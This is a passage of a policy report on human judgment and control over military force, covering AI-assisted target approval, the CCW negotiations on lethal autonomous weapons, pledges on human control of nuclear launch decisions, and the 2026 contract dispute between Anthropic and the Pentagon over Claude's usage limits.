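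Freedom to refuse is harder to observe. The Cove reminds its readers that they can say no. But B. described superiors who shouted for more targets, and others said a marked name was close to an order. Under that pressure, a formal right to refuse may have little effect. Refusal rates offer some evidence. If one proposal in ten is wrong and a reviewer rejects only one in a hundred, she is approving at least nine-tenths of the wrong ones. A high rate is weaker evidence, since she may be rejecting correct proposals.

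Finally, approvers need to learn about their errors and answer for careless ones. One of Abraham's sources said that mistakes "were treated statistically". An army that accepts that a tenth of its targets will be wrong gives an officer little reason to look for the error in the file before him. According to Ben Kimon, the IDF says its assessments after strikes have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. That total does not show whether anyone who approved a wrong target was disciplined or even told about it. The Cove proposes recording, for each AI-derived strike, the model, its stated confidence and the evidence people used to verify the target. Investigators could then compare what an officer knew with what he approved, and see whether he had checked anything beyond the machine's answer.

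## The United Nations text on context-appropriate human judgement and control

The CCW's expert group, where a single state can block a text, could not agree on either the Pentagon's phrase or Article 36's. The group spent three years trying to combine the two, and in September 2026 it agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements call for both judgment and control, but delegations still disagree about what that requires.

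### How the two words came together

CCW states did not choose between "judgment" and "control" in the eleven guiding principles they endorsed in 2019. Under the principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and some form of "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the weapons comply with the law. Britain's 2022 defence AI policy called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" commits a government to less than "control" does, and "context-appropriate" allows for the American view that no single level of human judgment suits every situation.

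By 2023, the expert group had already agreed on some limits on the types of target a weapon could engage and the duration and scope of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. States then gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or something weaker.

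Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft known as the rolling text. He called it his "best guess" at such a set of elements in a speech that the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The July 2024 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", as Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) shows. By November, "control" had replaced "involvement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a 2025 background paper by the chair whose title put judgement first. That order lasted until the final week of talks.

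Supporters of meaningful human control could accept the new phrase. Article 36 treated the July 2024 wording as equivalent to its own. In 2025 it told the group that either phrase would be an "overarching shorthand" for the human element, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Because a shorthand gets its meaning from what it stands for, the list of measures attached to the phrase mattered more than the phrase itself.

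### What the December 2025 draft required

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what the phrase involved before the final bargaining. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States should ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
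- limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, so that users can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- a means of deactivating the weapon in time, "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
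- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

The second measure covers most of what a commander sets when giving authorization in advance. Like the Pentagon's rule on time and area, it gives no figures.

A separate provision bans the use of a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on the attack as well as the weapon. The ICRC considers that the provision reflects the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The provision may therefore forbid little that was lawful before, but it makes clear that a commander cannot launch a weapon without first being able to anticipate its effects.

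The ICRC wanted two further limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which responds to the chair's July draft, proposes one of them, a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

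The other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but a weapon released then might strike after the bus has returned to its ordinary route and lost that status. A tank's status changes much less easily. The December draft's reference to "military objects" had offered some protection of this kind, but the July draft lacked the restriction. The chair's later summary of the adopted elements mentions neither of the ICRC's proposals.

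### Why "human" moved

In the final week the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human", which had applied to both nouns, applied only to the second. The phrase also no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph dealt with context, including the operational setting and the weapon's capabilities. Delegations gave their reasons in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

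Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain argued that armed forces control weapons in many ways, only some of which involve a person acting on the weapon. Its concern was that a person makes the legal judgment and that control measures then put it into effect.

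Norway wanted to keep "human judgement and control", and regarded even that as a major concession. It argued that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and be able to make the weapon follow their conclusions. A commander who correctly judges that an attack has become unlawful achieves little if he cannot stop the munition. Pakistan pointed out that "control" without "human" could include a machine controlling itself. It also wanted judgment to come before control, because a person must work out what the law requires before setting the weapon's limits.

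The two sides were closer than this suggests. Norway did not ask for constant, direct control. The ICRC told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. Greece accepted the new order because the draft also made clear that "human beings" exercise control, directly or indirectly. Norway was ready to accept it too if the surrounding paragraphs preserved Norway's meaning of human control.

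### What the drafters removed

The surrounding paragraphs lost substance in the last two days. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair circulated a revised draft and explained why he had deleted a provision against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Belgium warned against eroding the text any further.

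More cuts followed before the group adopted its report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria similarly complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting. The main losses since 2024 were these:

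| Provision | Where it had stood | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treating weapons with only nominal human input after activation as autonomous | July 2024 draft | Gone by December 2025 |
| Use only against "military objects" | December 2025 draft | Gone by July 2026 |
| Limit on the number of engagements | December 2025 draft | Missing from the chair's proposal in the final week |
| Rule against making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | December 2025 draft | Deleted on 3 September 2026 |
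| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | July 2026 draft | Absent from the adopted report |
| Ethical considerations | December 2025 draft | Absent from the adopted report |
| References to design and development | December 2025 draft | Absent from the adopted report |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | December 2025 draft | Absent from the adopted report, according to France |

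The first deletion attracted little attention. The deleted clause, in the July 2024 draft, would have counted a weapon as autonomous if its operator's input was only nominal, such as pressing a fire button whenever a light comes on. Article 36 supported the clause as a way to close loopholes. Without it, a state can argue that such a weapon falls outside the elements altogether because a person intervenes before every shot.

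Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC all asked to restore the limit on engagements. Others thought the phrase "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway replied that if a weapon needs new authorization after a set number of attacks, its results are more likely to match what the commander intended. The same rule would also expose a mistaken target profile after two or three strikes instead of twenty.

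The argument over predictability was partly about vocabulary. In a third United Nations transcript, Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and that engineers use "traceable" for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decisions, not for tracing an attack to a responsible person. Britain would have kept "explainable". Australia, France and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", because no weapon is perfectly predictable. Ukraine considered the existing wording on predictability and reliability common sense, because any responsible commander wants a weapon with both qualities. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report replaces the four terms with a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The new wording keeps the purpose of the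 rule but gives testers less to measure.

The loss of the rule on mission parameters could matter most for prior authorization. If a commander limits a munition to radars but the software can widen the target profile on its own, she has not really limited it. Israel had objected that lawful updates might occur within limits set beforehand, without a person approving each one. That is a fair point about a weapon that chooses a new route, but the draft barred only significant changes. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate would still cover the worst cases. That ban was paragraph 32 of the July draft, which Türkiye, a few hours before adoption, listed among the provisions worded with "must".

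### Judgment before activation

In 2025 the chair asked states whether people could exercise control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will. The states never fully agreed. His proposal in the final week let people exercise control indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that using the weapon would comply with the law.

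Norway thought this implied that a determination before activation is always enough. It said that this is sometimes true, but that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination would replace control, because a commander might satisfy the paragraph by judging a launch in good faith, regardless of her ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

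Both countries favoured an Irish proposal under which people would remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore answered that this seemed to require constant control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. If a missile is seconds away, no operator can usefully intervene. Norway replied that the wording did not require constant control. If the law calls for a judgment at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment.

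Norway's version would therefore add few requirements for a ship's gun, which finishes an engagement before a new judgment could be required. But the commander of a munition that searches for three days would need a way to communicate with it, or a much shorter authorization.

Israel, by contrast, objected that the word "determine" in the chair's text might imply that a person must make a legal decision about each use. It argued that the law requires a lawful result but does not prescribe how to reach it. Israel therefore wanted the paragraph to require only that the use of the weapon comply with the law. It also wanted measures taken before use to count among the relevant circumstances.

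The adopted report keeps the idea that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", as Italy told the preparatory meeting. Under that wording, people can complete their judgement before they activate the weapon in at least some attacks. Existing law, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, determines whether they can do so in every attack. States had not settled how that duty applies to a weapon that nobody can contact.

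Even the stronger December draft would have left this open. Its deactivation measure allowed a self-destruct mechanism instead of a means of recall, although such a mechanism cannot respond to a ceasefire.

### Three readings of the report

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September because the chair had "stopped the clock" on Friday afternoon. Just before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye asked to put its interpretation on the record. It understood the references to control and human judgment as creating no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and as not requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It took "must" in the text to describe only duties that each state already had. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its interpretation the new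 text does not bind it to the protocol's more detailed rules.

Türkiye also defended prior authorization. It read the measure on mission parameters, which was apparently still in the draft that afternoon, as permitting autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorized earlier. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

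The ICRC partly agrees. It told the group that control over a weapon's effects is not a new standard, because it follows from existing rules that require users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. But it concludes that states must apply all the listed measures to autonomous weapons, even if the details vary, and that a person must put the legal judgment into action. Türkiye and the ICRC can both say that the elements restate the law because they disagree about what the law already requires. The ICRC also wants rules that go beyond existing law, starting with its proposed ban on weapons that target people.

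Campaigners treat the report as a starting point for a treaty. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and warned that anything weaker would undo their progress. States adopted a weaker text, which Human Rights Watch then called significantly watered down but a sufficient foundation for negotiations, because it still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. The change of tone is understandable, since rejecting the report would have helped the governments that wanted no treaty.

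### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November consider and endorse the elements, and decide by consensus how the group should continue. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but starting negotiations requires consensus.

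Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It told the preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, that states should choose the forms of control themselves, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. The United States praised the agreed paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In March, both countries had opposed a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

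Austria and South Africa wanted the conference to open negotiations at once, and Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. India preferred more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. France favoured negotiations but would accept another mandate that could win consensus. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days if states only wanted to repeat the last mandate.

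In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the ICRC describing it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, so opponents could not block the resolution, but they have no legal duty to follow it. The Assembly had taken a broader view of the law than the expert group. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons alongside humanitarian law.

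The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press. Most countries at the conference supported binding rules, while Russia and the United States opposed them, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, relayed by Yeni Şafak.

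The conference ended early on 21 November with the compromise wording "develop" instead of "negotiate". The expert group has two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

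The new mandate commits states to produce a text, which the earlier one did not quite do, but it does not require the text to be legally binding. A state that opposes a treaty can spend two years improving the text and then withhold its consent to making it binding.

### Agreement or ambiguity

One explanation for the consensus is that governments' positions had moved closer together. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, as well as many informal consultations, and some of its results are precise. On the last day, the chair recorded what the group meant by a "specific group of targets", a phrase in its description of autonomous weapons. It means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

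That is almost the same as the Pentagon's distinction between selecting targets and describing them. The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its primary function. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count as autonomous even when its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. Governments had failed for a decade to agree on a description, and the United States and France welcomed this one.

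They also agree on more about human control than one would expect from the old slogans. No speaker in the September debate defended a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC accepted that human control need not be direct and constant. Pakistan said its position might be closer to an American proposal than it appeared, because the United States had also suggested that people should give effect to their judgments, including through measures taken before use.

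The other explanation, for which there is also good evidence, is that states chose wording each could read in its own way. Israel wanted the text to refer only to humanitarian law so that it would not bring in obligations from other areas of law. Norway wanted human rights law to count where it applies in war. Both were willing to consider the American wording "international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway took to include human rights law. The chair later used that wording to describe the adopted requirement, while Human Rights Watch describes the final text as limited to humanitarian law.

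Delegations were more open about leaving unresolved whether states must apply the listed measures. The ICRC and Bangladesh saw the measures as safeguards that states must apply, while Israel saw them as examples that a state may use where appropriate. Norway praised the chair's opening sentence as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and Pakistan agreed that if they could not be mandatory, they should at least not be optional.

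Each explanation holds for a different part of the text. States agree in substance, not only in wording, on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the need for a person to assess its likely effects. A commander who released a munition over a city without knowing what it would identify as a target would violate the elements on almost anyone's reading. States agree much less on what "control" requires. If a commander knows the area well, launches a weapon that will operate for three days and then loses her link to it, Israel could point to her judgment at launch and the limits she set, while Norway would ask how she could stop the attack if the facts changed.

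## Nuclear launch and the rule that a human decides

While the CCW's expert group debated when a machine may act on an earlier human judgment, several nuclear-armed governments promised that humans would continue to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are no longer than a sentence, and they differ in which steps before and after the decision they cover.

### The promises and their legal status

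According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), Britain said in June 2022 that it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. Two months later, in a joint working paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a government's decision to use nuclear weapons. A working paper records its sponsors' position and creates no treaty obligation.

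The Pentagon published its own version of this rule on 27 October 2022 in the unclassified Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy and strategy that the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) summarises. Under the review, the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

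In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, asked China and Russia to make similar declarations, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China did so that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. The official Chinese summary made the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the presidents signed no joint text.

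Congress put a related principle into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. The *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. An administration cannot withdraw a statute the way it can withdraw a posture review. But the section sets no test, penalty or reporting duty. It also does not define "positive human actions", just as the Pentagon never clearly defined the "positive human control" it required for the Patriot missile system.

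| Statement | Form | Warning and advice | Decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Joint working paper | Human control and involvement in "critical" actions | Made by governments | Human control and involvement in "critical" actions |
| US posture review, October 2022 | Pentagon policy | Human in the loop for "critical" actions | Made by the President | Human in the loop for "critical" actions |
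| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Summaries of a meeting | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | US statute | No human role specified | Made by the President | "Positive human actions" |

### Why this rule was easier to state

A CCW rule has to work for a ship's gun that fires within seconds, a munition that searches for hours and weapons that nobody has built yet. The nuclear promises concern one act, the use of nuclear weapons, which no country has carried out in more than 75 years, as the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) notes. Requiring a person to approve it every time barely affects an armed force's daily work. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and in the United States the decision belongs to the President, so nobody has to train thousands of lieutenants to exercise the right level of judgment.

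New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because this is the decision leaders would be least willing to hand to a machine. A president who promises to decide on nuclear war himself gives up nothing he wanted, whereas a navy that stopped its defenses from firing automatically could lose ships to missiles.

The one exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders. It might want retaliation to follow automatically so that its enemy gains nothing by striking first. The Biden-Xi sentence does not clearly forbid this, because a leader who switched on such a system during a crisis could say that a human had made the decision in advance. The American statute is harder to reconcile with automatic retaliation because it calls for human action when the order is carried out.

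The promises were also easy to make because they allowed the uses of AI that armed forces do want. According to the European Leadership Network (2025), the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) are considering AI for functions that might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions. Section 1638 supports using AI to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient.

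### The vote against a UN text

Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the Assembly adopted on 1 December. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they put those policies into practice.

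The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution quotes the Chinese-American affirmation and the promise made by France and Britain, but three of those four governments voted against it and the fourth, China, abstained.

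France explained the "no" votes on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) objects that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeats the three countries' commitment to human control. The objection has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits for verifying disarmament and reducing risk but not the better warning and planning that Congress had in mind. Still, this omission is a modest reason to reject a resolution whose main demand the three countries say they already meet.

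The United States had a broader reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI, which it had supported in 2024: it feared a step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The nuclear resolution calls for further work on common understandings and confidence-building measures, but it does not create such a regime.

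Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it regards human control of weapons with AI as an important constraint. But it opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them, the Arms Control Association reports.

### What governments said in 2026

The same disagreement returned at the NPT review conference in New York in spring 2026. The first draft of the final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, and several wanted the text to mention decisions on use too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Sethi and Samudra (2026) recount in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that Russia called the reference unnecessary and the drafters dropped it. They conclude that the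 nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility open as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts.

The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), this was mainly because Iran and the United States could not agree on a passage about Iran. The sentence on human control would therefore have failed even if Russia had accepted it.

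Russia's national report to the same conference said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in the Arms Control Association's unofficial translation. Russia thus described human control as its own practice but refused a common text about it. The American report promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. That promise is now the best evidence of the Trump administration's position, since the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March that he planned no new posture review and thought the 2018 declaratory policy "very good" (*US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

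China's most recent detailed statement, a white paper of November 2025, calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions. This wording covers more weapons than the Lima sentence but does not specifically mention the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a nuclear launch, though it is surely a major military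 action. A human can also be "involved" in a decision without making it. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

In early December, at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their arsenals entirely under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

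### Warnings and options prepared by software

A president who has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate relies on the warning system and his advisers for information. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports forty incoming missiles because of a sensor error, and offers three plans for a counterstrike but no option to wait. If the president picks one of the plans, a human has decided to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima sentence requires, but he has based the decision on a false report and a list that left out the right choice. As with the approval of targets in Gaza, the value of his approval depends on whether he can find the mistake.

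As with Patriot in 2003, false alarms can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. A hypothetical warning system might never miss a real attack and raise a false alarm on only one day in 100,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day were one in a million, an alarm would be genuine about one time in eleven. If a crisis raised that chance to one in a thousand, about 99 alarms in 100 would be genuine. A president therefore needs to judge how likely an enemy is to attack, as well as how accurate the system is. In practice, the president would know neither number well, since engineers cannot test a warning system against a real nuclear war.

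AI could also help him by recognising a false alarm that officers would have believed, or by detecting a real launch earlier and leaving more time to think. But the General Assembly worried that AI could shorten the time for a response and distort the information that leaders see. Klare adds that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems used to make a decision.

The joint promise of the United States, Britain and France covers more of this process than the Lima sentence because it includes actions "critical to informing" a decision. On a strict reading, a qualified officer would have to examine the sensor data before a warning reached the president, and planners would have to write the options or at least check them. On a loose reading, an officer would only have to read out the software's conclusion. None of the three governments' statements defines "critical". The usual meaning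 of "in the loop" doesn't help either, because it describes an operator who selects a weapon's targets, not an officer who assesses a warning.

A single order from the President can send many warheads to targets that planners chose long before. If AI had helped choose those targets, the President might approve the whole plan without knowing why it included a particular city or base. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists nuclear targeting, command and communications as possible uses of AI.

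### What outsiders cannot verify

Inspectors can count missiles, but a missile looks the same whether a person or a program gives the order to launch it. To check the promise that a human decides, they would need to examine some of a state's most secret software, which engineers could change the day after the visit. Even full access to the code would not show how long a president would deliberate, or whether his officers would dare to question a warning. No government has offered such access. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. It records statements from seven of the nine states, all but Israel and North Korea. Washington and Beijing have since set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents,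 according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The dialogue's announced purpose is to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and does not include inspections.

An unverified promise can still be believable if the government that made it has no reason to break it. This argument is fair for the launch decision, except for automatic retaliation. It is much weaker for warning and planning, where governments expect an advantage from AI and a loose reading of "informing" would let them use it freely.

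Governments could at least question one another about what they mean. The failed NPT document would have scheduled structured, in-person discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next review conference, in 2031. Other governments could then have asked the United States what its human in the loop does when a warning arrives.

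## The 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude by contract, refusing to supply it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. One court has struck down the declaration under the first statute, and another has upheld it under the second.

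### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

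At first the Pentagon did not object to the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's office is one of three that must approve the development of an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

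Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers on 9 January 2026, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The strategy also said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which an AI system does not do what people intend.

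This wording prevents a supplier from setting stricter limits than the law does, though it does not require the supplier to help break the law. That matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because the directive lets officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises.

### Anthropic's two limits

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He did not oppose them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power them. He also argued that these weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops without proper oversight, which they need and which does not yet exist. He had offered to work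 with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

Amodei's case against mass domestic surveillance depended much less on reliability. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with the technology.

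The weapons limit is clearer than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its boundaries are still uncertain. When a person watches a ship's gun that selects and engages targets by itself, humans are not out of the loop "entirely". A decision-support system falls outside the limit as long as someone approves each target, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, as one in Gaza said he did, would not breach it.

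### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied his company was a danger and the second implied Claude was essential. He refused on 26 February and promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wished.

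At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Amodei had said the label was reserved for adversaries of the United States and had never before been applied to an American company. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

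### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces a red line against using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language published on the same page is narrower, because it applies the limit only where some other rule requires human control.

| Wording | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
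|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's January instruction | "Any lawful use" | "Any lawful use" |
| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI's contract, as amended on 2 March | Will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Not to be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws |

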